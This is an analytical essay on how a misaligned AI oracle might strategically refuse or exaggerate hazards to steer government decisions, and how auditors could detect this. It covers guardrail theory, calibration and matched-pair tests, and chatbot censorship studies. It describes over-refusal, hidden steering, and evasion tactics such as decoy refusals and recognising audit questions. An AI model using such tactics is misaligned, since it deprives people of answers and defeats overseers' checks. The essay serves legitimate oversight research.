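Bengio and colleagues have a good reply to the worry about strategic refusal. They argue that training ignores the effects of the predictor's answers, so the predictor has no incentive to get the barrier built. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) describes the aim as separating understanding from preferences about how the world unfolds.

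The predictor's loss is zero only if every answer matches the honest posterior, and developers can't use the effects of its answers even to choose between saved versions of the model. They may later record those effects as ordinary data for a new training run, but can't use them to score the current predictor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio emphasised that they don't train the predictor by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its outputs.

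So a predictor that exaggerated the danger of the cost figure would gain nothing in training if the government then built the barrier. It would also lose accuracy, because the training objective penalises overestimating hazards as well as underestimating them, and developers must give questions about harm a minimum weight in training. A misaligned oracle would need many useful errors to steer policy for years, so the rarity argument applies again. If it needed one particular false alarm in each of 50 votes, the rough arithmetic gives a share of 10^−100.

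This is a strong reason not to expect sustained, deliberate steering from a predictor that developers actually train this way. It is much weaker evidence about any single refusal. Suppose the true chance of H is 0.10% and the predictor reports 0.12%. Under the logarithmic score, a common choice of loss, this error adds about 0.00002 to the expected loss on that question. Training pushes against the error so weakly that an otherwise accurate predictor could easily keep it.

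Bengio and colleagues also formalise the idea that the predictor has no stake in the future. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. Swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss is one such relabelling. They prove that the honest posterior has this property, and they require the training process to treat relabelled predictors alike.

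In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and the published forecast influences each step. A consequence-invariant predictor can't steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that policy would steer it to −5. But it can steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image. Building the barrier and abandoning it have different causes and probabilities, so they aren't mirror images, and there is probably no relabelling that swaps them. If so, consequence-invariance would do little to stop a predictor from favouring one, though the lack of any reward for doing so would still matter.

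Their accuracy guarantee is also of limited help, because one of its main parts, "epistemic caution", only concerns unjustified confidence. A predictor fails if it gives a hazard a probability near zero when the honest posterior does not. If it reports 5% when the honest figure is 0.1%, it is less confident, so it doesn't fail. According to the summary of Bengio's talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the system he describes may withhold knowledge but won't lie. This is more reassuring about false answers than about missing ones.

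### Whether the appendices cover false alarms

The appendices to the 2026 paper contain no bound on exaggerated hazards. The closest result concerns what happens as computing power grows without limit and the predictor approaches the honest posterior. Its refusals should then approach honest refusals, except perhaps for answers right at the threshold. This would eliminate false alarms as well as missed dangers, but the result doesn't establish how much computing power is enough. With a base rate of 0.1%, the error would have to fall to about one chance in 10,000 before a threshold of 0.1 became reliable.

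According to a refined estimate in another appendix, dangerous predictors become exponentially rarer as the number of possible questions grows, provided that causing H takes coordinated errors on a particular set of questions and that training doesn't easily produce those errors. The appendix adds that starting a predictor with all its forecasts near 50% helps, because the predictor then starts far from dismissing any danger. But this starting point also overestimates every rare hazard. That wouldn't necessarily cause refusals, since the guardrail compares two forecasts and both would start near 50%, but it offers no protection against refusals.

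The remaining replies mostly favour more refusals. If a question is ambiguous, a hazardous reading should make the guardrail more likely to withhold the answer. If the predictor's approximation is poor, the system should abstain. The paper also concedes that it only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a system to report what it internally represents.

The theorem could be extended to false alarms, because its proof works for any set of predictors that one chooses to call dangerous. Let S be an outcome that someone might want to steer towards, such as approval of the barrier. Designers could call a predictor dangerous if

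| log-odds(S under the guarded predictor) − log-odds(S under the guarded honest posterior) |

exceeded some limit. The vertical bars mean that a shift in either direction counts. Constant refusal would no longer be safe by definition, because it could change the vote compared with what honest answers would have led to. But the authors would need a new argument that such predictors are rare. One false alarm might be enough to change a vote, and if errors of 0.1 in log-odds were common in a band, many predictors there would cause that false alarm by accident.

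### How extra caution creates cover

An earlier proposal relied even more on overestimating danger. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that must decide which of an AI agent's actions to block without knowing which theory of the world is true. It compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. Following the majority could be disastrous if the correct member is outvoted. But if the committee acts on the highest estimate of harm from any member, that estimate can't be lower than the correct member's.

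Some theories are too implausible to deserve this power, so the guardrail keeps a list of plausible ones. It ranks theories by their probability given the data. A theory makes the list if it has at least a share k of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. (The paper calls this cut-off α, but it is unrelated to the α in the 2026 rule.) The result is

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory on the list

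This bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that k is smaller than δ times the true theory's probability before any data came in. If that starting probability was 1% and designers want 95% confidence, k has to be below 0.0005. A simpler version for independent data uses the single theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. It holds only after enough data, and the paper doesn't specify how much.

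Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and they put the chance that an answer causes harm at 0.1%, 0.5% and 20%. Averaging these estimates, weighted by each theory's probability, gives about 0.5%. With k at 0.05, the third theory is off the list and the estimate is also 0.5%. With k at 0.01, the third theory is on the list and the estimate rises to 20%. A guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would then block the answer because of a theory that is 98% likely to be wrong. An official who investigated the refusal would find a genuine theory behind it and no sign of manipulation.

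Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails in a simulated game. An agent could pull any of ten levers with unknown average payoffs, and each pull taught it something about all of them. If a payoff exceeded a set limit, the machine exploded and the game ended, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. Each game lasted up to 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

With k close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action. Explosions were rare, but the agent also earned little, even when the researchers raised the guardrail's risk threshold. With k close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories.

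The ten-lever game shows that an honest guardrail can refuse nearly everything if its designers want strong protection against underestimating harm, though the game is very different from a government consulting an oracle. Bengio and colleagues list this problem first among their open problems. They warn that some simple theories might keep classifying harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data the system had seen. Their bound gives a ceiling on the true danger, but they have no limit on how far the estimate can exceed the true danger.

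A more cautious refusal rule would make strategic refusal easier. In the worked example about project values, suppose such a rule made an honest oracle refuse 10% of answers instead of 1%, regardless of the projects' value. A misaligned oracle could then hide everything below 0.24 from wary officials, up from 0.09. If the honest oracle refused 50% of answers, that limit would be 0.41. Each refusal would also look less suspicious, because more of them would be honest.

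### Choices for the rule-writer

The event named in the refusal rule determines how easily a predictor can invent an excuse to refuse. "Serious economic harm" is so broad that almost any cost forecast might contribute to it. With a much narrower event, such as "a bank failure that requires a state rescue within twelve months", the predictor would have to claim that its answer raises the chance of that specific event. But a narrow event leaves out other dangers, such as a war with the neighbouring country. Designers can partly avoid this by listing several narrow events and recording which one triggered each refusal.

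They also need a baseline that matches what will happen if the oracle is silent. If ministers are going to vote anyway, the forecast for silence should include the consequences of voting without the answer, and H should include the worst of them. Otherwise the rule treats the lack of an answer as harmless. When assessing the predictor as a whole, it is useful to compare it with one that always abstains to find answers that cause harm. To find refusals that cause harm, they have to compare it with what an honest predictor would have released, which is much harder to estimate.

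The threshold involves a more direct trade-off. Suppose designers replace the log-odds threshold of 0.1 with a rule that blocks an answer only if it adds at least one percentage point to the chance of H. To hide the cost figure, a predictor would then have to raise its forecast from 0.1% to 1.1%, instead of to about 0.11%. The logarithmic score would penalize this lie over 400 times as heavily as a false report of 0.12%, so training would discourage it much more strongly. But the new rule would also release an answer that really did raise the chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A government might accept that increase if the catastrophe were the collapse of one project's lenders, but it probably shouldn't if the catastrophe were a pandemic that could kill millions.

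Finally, somebody has to decide what happens after a refusal, because the 2026 rule covers only the refusal itself. A government could make the authors' assumption about inaction true by postponing any vote if the oracle has refused to answer a question about it. An oracle that wanted the barrier built would then gain nothing from hiding the barrier's cost, at least until the vote took place. But an oracle that opposed the barrier could block it for as long as it kept refusing.

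## Why a refusal is hard to check

If a government postpones its vote whenever the oracle refuses to answer a relevant question, somebody has to work out whether the refusal was justified, or the vote may never take place. Suppose the government gives this job to an auditor, who starts with the oracle's refusal to give the cost of the estuary barrier. The oracle says that releasing the figure would raise the chance of a banking collapse.

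### Reading the answer, or the reason for withholding it

The auditor might first ask to see the figure in private. That might be safe, because the supposed danger comes from depositors and lenders learning the cost, and one discreet reader need not tell them. But even one reader of the answer to the sabotage question adds to the danger, because anyone who knows where to place the explosive charge could use that knowledge, sell it or reveal it under threat. The auditor also has to decide whether an answer is safe to read before he has read it, and the only detailed forecast of the danger comes from the oracle.

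Even if reading the withheld answer does the checker no harm, it can put him in an awkward position. Suppose he learns that a barrier will cost 9 billion euros and agrees that the figure is too dangerous to release. He must then watch ministers vote on an estimate of 4 billion, because any hint that they should reconsider would reveal part of the answer.

He could instead ask the oracle why it won't answer. It might say that depositors would withdraw their money from the banks lending to the project. But a low cost wouldn't frighten depositors, so he could infer that the project's cost is high. If the oracle said only that an answer would threaten financial stability, it would reveal less, but he would have almost nothing to test.

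Courts have the same trouble with witnesses who refuse to answer because they might incriminate themselves. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the US Supreme Court described the compromise that judges had reached. The judge considers the question and its setting, and accepts the refusal without hearing more if an answer, or an explanation for not answering, might be dangerous. Under an early version of this rule, from Aaron Burr's trial in 1807, only the witness decides what his answer would be.

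An auditor could apply the same test by asking whether any plausible answer to the question could cause the catastrophe the oracle names. The sabotage question passes easily. A question about the width of a shipping lock would probably fail, so the auditor could reject that refusal without seeing the answer. The cost question also passes, because a high enough figure might cause a bank run. The auditor can use this test to reject absurd refusals, but a misaligned oracle can still withhold a harmless answer if another plausible answer to the same question would have been dangerous.

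### Testing a hazard by releasing answers

Suppose the oracle withholds the cost figure and no bank collapses. The auditor would see the same thing whether the refusal prevented a collapse or there was never any danger.

After a refusal, people can check the guardrail's forecast for silence against events, but not its forecast for answering. The oracle's 97 correct answers don't solve this problem, because they show that it can predict geology and shipping, not that it is honest about what would happen if it released the cost.

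The direct test would be to release answers and count the catastrophes. If each release has a chance p of causing one, and the releases are independent, the chance of n releases without a catastrophe is

(1 − p)^n

To show with 95% confidence that the hazard is below p, the auditor needs enough safe releases to bring this chance down to 5%. For a hazard of 1 in 1,000,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

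so he needs about 3,000 releases and no catastrophe.

| Hazard to rule out | Releases needed without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

This trial would be too dangerous to allow. If the hazard were 1 in 1,000, the level the auditor wants to rule out, the 2,995 releases would cause about three catastrophes on average. Even if the hazard were 1 in 10,000, there would be a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe.

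The auditor also wouldn't learn much about the barrier from the trial. There is only one cost figure, and once people know it, releasing it again tests nothing. The auditor would have to use thousands of answers to similar questions and assume that they are equally dangerous, but one could be very hazardous and the other 2,999 harmless.

A guardrail can also act on much smaller differences than this trial could detect. For example, a false rise from 0.10% to 0.12% was enough to block the cost figure. To tell those two rates apart at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the auditor would need about 430,000 cases in which the oracle answered and another 430,000 in which it refused.

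### Comparing the oracle's forecast with other evidence

The auditor can ask the government's economists to estimate the danger instead. If they see no reason why publishing the cost would affect the banks, they may be right, or the oracle may have found a chain of loans that they missed. The government built the oracle because it forecasts better than they do, so their disagreement is only weak evidence against the refusal. If the auditor always sides with the oracle, its refusals go unchecked, but if he always sides with the economists, he loses its warnings about dangers that only it can foresee.

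An oracle's record in past disagreements is a poor guide to whether its refusals can be trusted, even if it turned out to be right in nine out of ten. The record covers only questions that it answered and whose outcomes people could later see. A misaligned oracle has good reason to be accurate on those questions, since a good record makes people believe its refusals.

Next he could check whether the oracle's account is consistent. Suppose he gets permission to read the whole file. It contains a cost of 9 billion euros, a forecast that publication would raise the chance of a collapse, and an explanation linking the cost to the loans and the loans to the depositors. Even if these all fit together, that wouldn't show the hazard is real, because the same system produced the answer, the hazard estimate and the explanation, and it could have invented the hazard and a matching reason for it.

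A consistent file is only weak evidence that the oracle is honest. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that the oracle is misaligned. An honest oracle would produce a consistent file 99% of the time, and a misaligned one 95% of the time, because it occasionally slips up. Reading a consistent file should lower his suspicion only to about 9.6%, while reading an inconsistent one should raise it to about 36%. The check is still worth making because an inconsistency would be much stronger evidence than its absence.

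Asking a second copy of the oracle has the same weakness, because two copies with the same training will share errors and perhaps preferences.

### Asking what the oracle really expects

If the auditor asks the oracle, "Do you really expect this catastrophe?", he can learn from a "yes" only if he has some assurance that it matches the system's internal forecast. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem of getting a model to report information it represents internally. In its example, a model is trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and people use it to search for actions that lead to a future that looks good on camera. Some of those actions work by tampering with the cameras, and the model may represent the tampering internally while predicting footage that looks fine.

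EleutherAI, an AI research group, warns that when a system knows things people don't, people can't be sure of recovering that information. The most common approach, according to the group's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is some version of asking the model what it thinks.

Training the oracle to answer the auditor's question honestly is difficult. Suppose officials use 1,000 practice cases in which experts already know how dangerous an answer would be. An oracle that reports its own forecast gets every case right, but so does one that predicts what the experts believe and repeats it. The officials can't tell which kind they have trained, because the two give different replies only when the oracle foresees something the experts don't, and nobody has a correct answer to train on in those cases.

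A refusal is harder to check than the camera example. Somebody could, at least in principle, go and look at whatever the cameras were supposed to show. After a refusal, seeing whether the banking system collapses wouldn't settle what the release would have done, because the release never happened.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues claim to ease part of the problem. Their predictor learns from data that separates statements about the world from records of what people said. An auditor could therefore ask for the probability that publishing the cost will cause a bank to collapse, rather than what an economist would say about it. The predictor can also work with an Explainer, a component that generates intermediate statements relevant to the question. The predictor gives each statement a probability and uses these probabilities in its final forecast.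 Training penalises explanations that sound plausible but don't support their conclusions.

For the cost refusal, the intermediate statements might be that three banks hold most of the project's debt and that depositors would hear about the figure within a week. The auditor can check the first statement against the banks' accounts. This is better than having only a hazard estimate, because a false statement about the loans would give him grounds to reject the refusal.

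The method is less able to catch small exaggerations. Suppose a collapse requires five steps, each with a 25% chance if the previous ones have happened, so the chance of all five is about 0.098%. If the predictor reports 26% for each step, the total rises to 0.119%, which is enough to cross a log-odds threshold of 0.1 if the chance under silence is 0.098%. The explanation is consistent, and no auditor could show that any of the five numbers was wrong.

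The predictor can also return a forecast without using the Explainer, which leaves no intermediate statements to read. Designers could require an explanation for every refusal, but they would again have to decide who can safely read it.

Bengio and colleagues concede that the predictor could hold beliefs in an internal form that never appears in the Explainer's sentences, and that this problem remains unsolved. They also worry that an optimiser hidden in the predictor's weights could give coherent explanations while steering the outputs that matter for safety. They reply that such an optimiser would either show up in the explanations or have to keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalises. They say their safety guarantees therefore don't require a complete solution. This reply, like their argument that dangerous predictors are rare, is much weaker against a single exaggerated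 hazard.

Auditors of existing language models often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

### An accident report that the judges never read

*United States v. Reynolds* shows what can happen when a court accepts a refusal because the claimed danger sounds plausible. In October 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

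Fisher (2007) recounts in *The State Secrets Privilege* that the government at first refused without mentioning military secrets. It relied mainly on rules about official files and hearsay. After the trial judge ruled for the widows, the Secretary of the Air Force filed a formal claim that disclosure would harm the public interest because the aircraft had been carrying confidential equipment on a confidential mission. A senior Air Force lawyer swore that the government could not release the material "without seriously hampering national security". He offered to let the three surviving crew members testify about anything unclassified.

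The trial judge asked to read the report himself. The government refused, so he treated its negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed, but in 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the decision without reading the report. It reasoned that the plane was testing secret equipment, so there was a "reasonable danger" that the report would mention that equipment. The Court said that in such a case even a judge alone in his chambers should not insist on seeing the document. It also thought the widows should have accepted the offer to question the crew. They later settled for $170,000.

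There was precedent for private reading. Fisher describes a 1949 case in which a judge read the Navy's report on another air crash, found no military secret in it and ordered its release.

In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found that the Air Force had declassified the B-29 report. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the report mentioned "secret electronic gear" without giving details, and otherwise described the negligence behind the accident. The committee also reports that the families argued in a petition that mistakes by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew had caused the crash, and that the secret project had nothing to do with it. Fisher adds that the report disproved the government's earlier answer to the widows that it had not prescribed engine modifications to prevent overheating and reduce the risk of fire.

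The families asked the courts to find that the government had committed fraud. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), the Third Circuit, which had sided with the widows half a century earlier, ruled against the families. It required clear and convincing evidence that an officer of the court had intentionally committed fraud against the court and had in fact deceived it. Because the families alleged false statements under oath, they also had to show that those statements had no reasonable truthful interpretation.

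The decision depended largely on what the word "its" referred to. The Secretary had objected to "any disclosure of its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families said "its" referred to the secret equipment. The judges thought it more naturally referred to the aircraft, and noted that the widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in the 1950s. The report contained information about how the B-29 worked, so on that reading the Secretary's claim could be true even if the report revealed nothing about the equipment.

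Fisher (2008) disagrees in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, his testimony to a Senate committee as a constitutional law specialist at the Library of Congress. He says the documents contain no state secrets and that the executive branch misled the Supreme Court, which "allowed itself to be misled". On this reading, the government hid its own negligence by claiming a danger that did not exist, and the Court could have discovered this by reading a single report.

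The government argues that the report was more sensitive in 1950 than it looks now. The Department of Justice's *Herring v. United States* brief quotes the trial court in the fraud case, which called decisions about secrecy "predictive judgments" and thought officials at the time were better placed to make them. The report described an "electronics project" that needed an aircraft able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or more, and it detailed the plane's engine problems and their remedies. The trial court thought such details could have endangered national security in the wrong hands. The Third Circuit did not need to decide that point, but remarked that it would be nearly impossible to know which minor details a Soviet spy would have wanted fifty years earlier.

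Fisher has good reason to say that a judge should have read the report. It contained evidence that would have helped the widows, so the government had an interest in withholding it. But this doesn't prove that the secrecy claim was false, because the report could both embarrass the Air Force and help a spy. Everyone in the later case could read what the government had withheld, and they still disagreed about the danger of releasing it.

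An oracle's auditor would usually know less, because he might never see the answer and can't be sure what the oracle wants, whereas the Air Force plainly had an interest in avoiding blame. He can, however, avoid the argument over "its" by requiring a precise claim at the time of refusal. For example, he could check "Two named banks would probably fail within a month" against the banks' accounts and might find it inconsistent with them, while "Disclosure would be prejudicial to the public interest" is much harder to disprove.

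### What no audit could settle

An auditor can't observe what would have happened if the oracle had answered instead of refusing. The auditor can only infer it from other cases or from a model of the banking system, and either inference could be wrong. If an honest oracle and a misaligned one would behave identically in every situation the auditor can create, the auditor can't tell them apart by behaviour alone. Looking inside the oracle might still reveal a difference. Nobody has a reliable way to do that, but nobody has proven it impossible.

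The accuracy of the cost figure is much easier to check. The government can pay for an independent estimate, and if it builds the barrier, it will eventually learn the actual cost. It can also inspect the banks' loans, or have someone with clearance read the answer under seal, at some risk of a leak. These checks wouldn't reveal the oracle's motive, but they could show that part of its stated reason was false.

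Accidental leaks could also help the auditor if the oracle claimed a large danger. Suppose five refused answers leak soon after the refusals, while conditions are much the same, and no catastrophe follows. If the oracle had put the chance of catastrophe at 50% for each, and the cases were independent, there would be only a 3% chance of this result if its forecasts were accurate. Had it claimed 0.12% for each, that chance would be more than 99%, so the auditor would learn almost nothing. A rule that permits refusals only for large, specific and imminent dangers therefore gives the auditor some chance of catching false claims, but it means releasing answers that carry smaller risks.

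## Auditing refusals with questions whose answers are known

Leaks are rare, so an auditor who waits for them will miss most small exaggerations of hazard. He can learn more by asking a reference set of questions whose answers, or true hazard, he already knows. He can then measure how often the oracle refuses without good reason and whether its refusals favour one side. He can also have someone read a random sample of the withheld answers under seal, and the rest once the danger has passed.

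### Harmless questions that resemble the refused ones

Suppose the oracle has refused several questions about the cost of public works, each time on the grounds that the figure might start a run on the banks that lend to the project. The auditor writes questions with the same subject and wording whose answers couldn't start a run. The costs of projects finished decades ago are harmless because anybody can look them up, but they make a weak test. No vote depends on them, so even a misaligned oracle has no reason to refuse.

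A better question would be about the cost of a tax-funded project that ministers haven't voted on yet. No bank is lending to the project, so revealing its cost can't frighten a lender's depositors, and the oracle can see this too. An honest oracle therefore has little reason to refuse, but one that wants the project built still has a motive to refuse. The auditor shouldn't mention that the ministry will publish the figure anyway, because the oracle would then gain nothing by withholding it.

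If the oracle answers 59 such questions without refusing any, the auditor can be 95% confident that it refuses fewer than 5% of questions like them. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 answers without a refusal. The same arithmetic applies to releasing answers and counting catastrophes, but here the answers are harmless.

The auditor then compares this rate with the rate on live questions. Suppose the oracle refuses 2 of 200 reference questions and 12 of 80 live questions about cost. If it were only overcautious about costs in general, it would have refused about one of the 80. The other eleven refusals need another explanation, which could be real danger or a preference about the outcome. If it had refused 30 of the 200 reference questions, it would be refusing harmless questions as often as live ones, and the auditor would have little reason to believe its warnings about costs, whether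 the refusals came from error or strategy.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, used this kind of comparison on chatbots. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them from China. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, and the others refused less than 3%. This gap might arise because developers in China build more timid models or train them on different text. To test such explanations, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions. They had picked these by judgement, then confirmed that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information on each topic. The gap was much smaller on these questions, so general timidity could not explain all of the gap across the full set.

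The Baidu check is worth copying because it gives evidence of harmlessness that doesn't come from the models under test. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. A reference set can show that refusals depend on the topic, but the auditor still has to find out why.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as a refusal. Pan and Xu found answers that avoided the question, such as a reply about internet censorship that left out the filtering system and praised lawful management of the internet. An oracle could likewise answer a question about cost with two pages on why costs are hard to estimate. The auditor should therefore count a reply as a refusal if an official couldn't use it to answer the question.

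### How auditors can catch false uncertainty

Ordinary classifiers, which sort inputs such as images or loan applications into categories, raise a similar problem. Many abstain when their confidence in the best category falls below a threshold. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, showed that a dishonest institution can train its model to report low confidence about a group of people it wants to turn away, even though the model still classifies them correctly. A lender could then send those applicants into a slow review process and blame the model's uncertainty.

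Checking accuracy doesn't expose the abuse. In one experiment, a model sorted photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images, into 20 broad groups such as trees. Researchers suppressed the model's confidence on pictures of willows, which were 1% of the data. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 83.98% to 83.92%, and accuracy on willows stayed at about 92%.

The detection method compares confidence with accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in each of 1,000 predictions, about 900 of them should be right. If it claims 20% confidence in another 1,000 and gets 900 right, it is reporting far less confidence than its performance warrants. The auditor sorts predictions on a reference set into bands by confidence and calculates

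calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of predictions in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the willow experiment, this error rose from 0.066 to 0.182. Most of that increase must have come from images that weren't targeted, because by the formula, changing the confidence of the targeted 1% can move the total by at most 0.02. The extra training may have disturbed the model's confidence more widely. The clearest sign of the abuse was a gap of 0.58 between accuracy and confidence in the band where the willows ended up. Checking every band separately, as the method does, is therefore important when the abuse affects only a few cases.

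An institution might refuse to hand over its model, or might show the auditor a different one. Rabanser and colleagues address this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The institution first commits to a fixed model. It then proves that this model produced the predictions on the reference set and that the error in every band is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

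The reference set has to include cases from the targeted group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of those cases, the abuse became much harder to detect. If the model targeted willows, an auditor with no pictures of them would see only a slight loss of confidence on similar images. The researchers treat a failed check as a reason to investigate further. It doesn't prove dishonesty, since models can be badly calibrated by accident.

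The computation required is another limit. For a loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case on a laptop, so a reference set of 9,000 cases would take about an hour. For the image models, the estimate was up to 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image. At that rate, 10,000 images would take more than five weeks. A large language model has many thousands of times as many parameters as the network that sorted the willows, so proving even a few of its answers this way could be impractical. A government that controls its own oracle can avoid the need for these proofs by letting the auditor inspect the model directly.

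### What carries over to forecasts of catastrophe

If an oracle claims that it can't estimate the barrier's cost, the auditor can test the claim by asking about many projects whose true costs he knows and comparing the oracle's confidence with its accuracy. If the oracle professes uncertainty about these costs but is usually right, its claim about the barrier is suspect.

A refusal under a catastrophe clause depends instead on an estimate of the hazard. Unlike the willow pictures, hazard estimates for withheld answers have no correct labels to compare them with, so the auditor can't sort them into bands and check them against events.

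The auditor can label some answers in the reference set as harmless because they are already public and have caused no disaster. If the oracle claims that each of 1,000 such answers has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, it is predicting about 50 catastrophes that didn't happen. This check exposes large exaggerations on harmless questions. It provides little evidence about a claim that an answer would raise the chance of collapse from 0.10% to 0.12%, and none about whether the oracle is honest when an answer might be dangerous.

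The two cases also differ in who is dishonest. In Rabanser and colleagues' scenario, the institution manipulates the model, and the model treats a willow in the reference set like any other willow. A misaligned oracle might recognise an audit question and answer it for that reason. Proving that the government is consulting the same model that passed the audit wouldn't help, because the same model can behave differently when the stakes differ. The auditor can make reference questions harder to recognise by mixing them with ordinary questions, in the same format and from the same officials.

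### Testing whether refusals lean one way

A misaligned oracle refuses a question because of how the answer would affect a decision, so its refusals should favour one side. The auditor can't check this just by sorting the refused questions, because he doesn't know their answers. The answer to the cost question, for example, could have strengthened or weakened the case for the barrier.

The auditor can solve this with matched pairs of questions. Suppose similar tax-funded barriers are proposed for two estuaries, and an independent team has privately found that one will cost twice the ministry's estimate and the other will cost half its estimate. The auditor asks the oracle what each barrier will cost, changing only the name of the estuary. If the oracle answers both questions or refuses both, the pair doesn't show whether its refusals favour one decision. If it refuses only one, he notes whether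 the withheld answer would have favoured building that barrier or not building it. Over many pairs, an honest oracle's one-sided refusals should split about evenly between the two, provided the answers in each pair are equally dangerous.

How many refusals he needs depends on how strong a lean he wants to detect. If p is the share of refusals on the more common side, the usual approximation is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

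The 1.96 limits the chance of falsely accusing an honest oracle to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the lean if it exists. For a lean of 60:40, n is about 194. If the non-strategic refusals split evenly, a 60:40 lean means one refusal in five is strategic.

| Lean | Strategic share of refusals | Refusals needed | Strategic refusals among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80:20 | 60% | 20 | 12 |
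| 70:30 | 40% | 47 | 19 |
| 60:40 | 20% | 194 | 39 |
| 55:45 | 10% | 783 | 78 |

The oracle in the earlier worked example made nine strategic refusals for every justified one. Its refusals would lean about 95:5, and the auditor would probably notice within ten of them. An oracle that expected this test would mix in other refusals to weaken the lean. As the last column shows, a weaker lean lets it make more strategic refusals before the auditor has enough evidence.

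Collecting 194 one-sided refusals takes a long time. If the oracle refuses 3% of questions, the auditor has to ask roughly 6,500 questions, and more if some pairs produce two refusals. He can't speed this up by repeating the same question, because 100 refusals to state one barrier's cost are evidence about only that barrier.

The independent team will also sometimes misjudge which side an answer favours. If it does so in a fifth of cases, a true lean of 60:40 will look like 56:44, and the auditor will need about 540 refusals to detect it. If he tests 20 policy areas separately, he has a 64% chance of finding at least one false lean in an honest oracle. Correcting for this raises the requirement to about 370 refusals in each area, even if the team makes no mistakes.

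A clever oracle could also use decoys. For every refusal that helps the barrier, it could refuse a question whose answer would have helped some trivial project it doesn't care about, so that the refusals split evenly. The auditor can respond by grading each question's importance before he sees whether the oracle refused it, and testing the important ones separately, though this leaves him with fewer refusals to count.

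### What matched pairs revealed about chatbots

Matched pairs work well on existing chatbots, where refusals are common and researchers can ask thousands of questions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four models from Chinese developers refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of the same requests about a foreign country. They refused 28.5% of the requests about invented places, so the high rate for China was not caused simply by mentioning a place.

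Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request supported or opposed the government. When requests only expressed an opinion, the Chinese models refused 41.7% of the critical ones and 23.6% of the supportive ones. An oracle's auditor would look for a similar gap, because the two kinds of request differ only in which side they help. But the models refused requests to organise people more often, whichever side the requests helped, and the rate for supportive requests rose from 23.6% to 53.7%. An auditor who tested only for a lean towards the government would have missed this larger effect.

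In the same study, comparing overall refusal rates gave much weaker evidence than comparing matched requests. Liu and colleagues first tested whether the Chinese models were especially likely to refuse political requests, compared with American models and with other harmful requests of similar severity. They found a difference of 18.4 percentage points. But when they shuffled the models' nationalities at random, about a quarter of the arrangements gave a difference at least that large, and leaving out two American models eliminated the difference. With only eight models, the result depended too much on which ones they included. The matched requests avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself.

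When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political answers deflected the request without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting only open refusals would have made the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were.

Other audits found similar contrasts. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports that models refused 14% of requests for critical political material about permissive jurisdictions and 34% about restrictive ones. In one example from that study, described in AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one criticising Thailand's king or China's leader. Refusals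 can also vary with the language of the question. According to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered political questions factually in English refused or steered the reader when asked in Chinese.

Changing the language would probably reveal less about an oracle, because the cost of the barrier would affect a vote in much the same way in any language. To test an oracle, the auditor has to change the answer and the decision that depends on it.

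### Comparing models when the answers are public

An auditor can also compare several models' replies to the same question. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. About 3.3% of the 156,486 responses were refusals.

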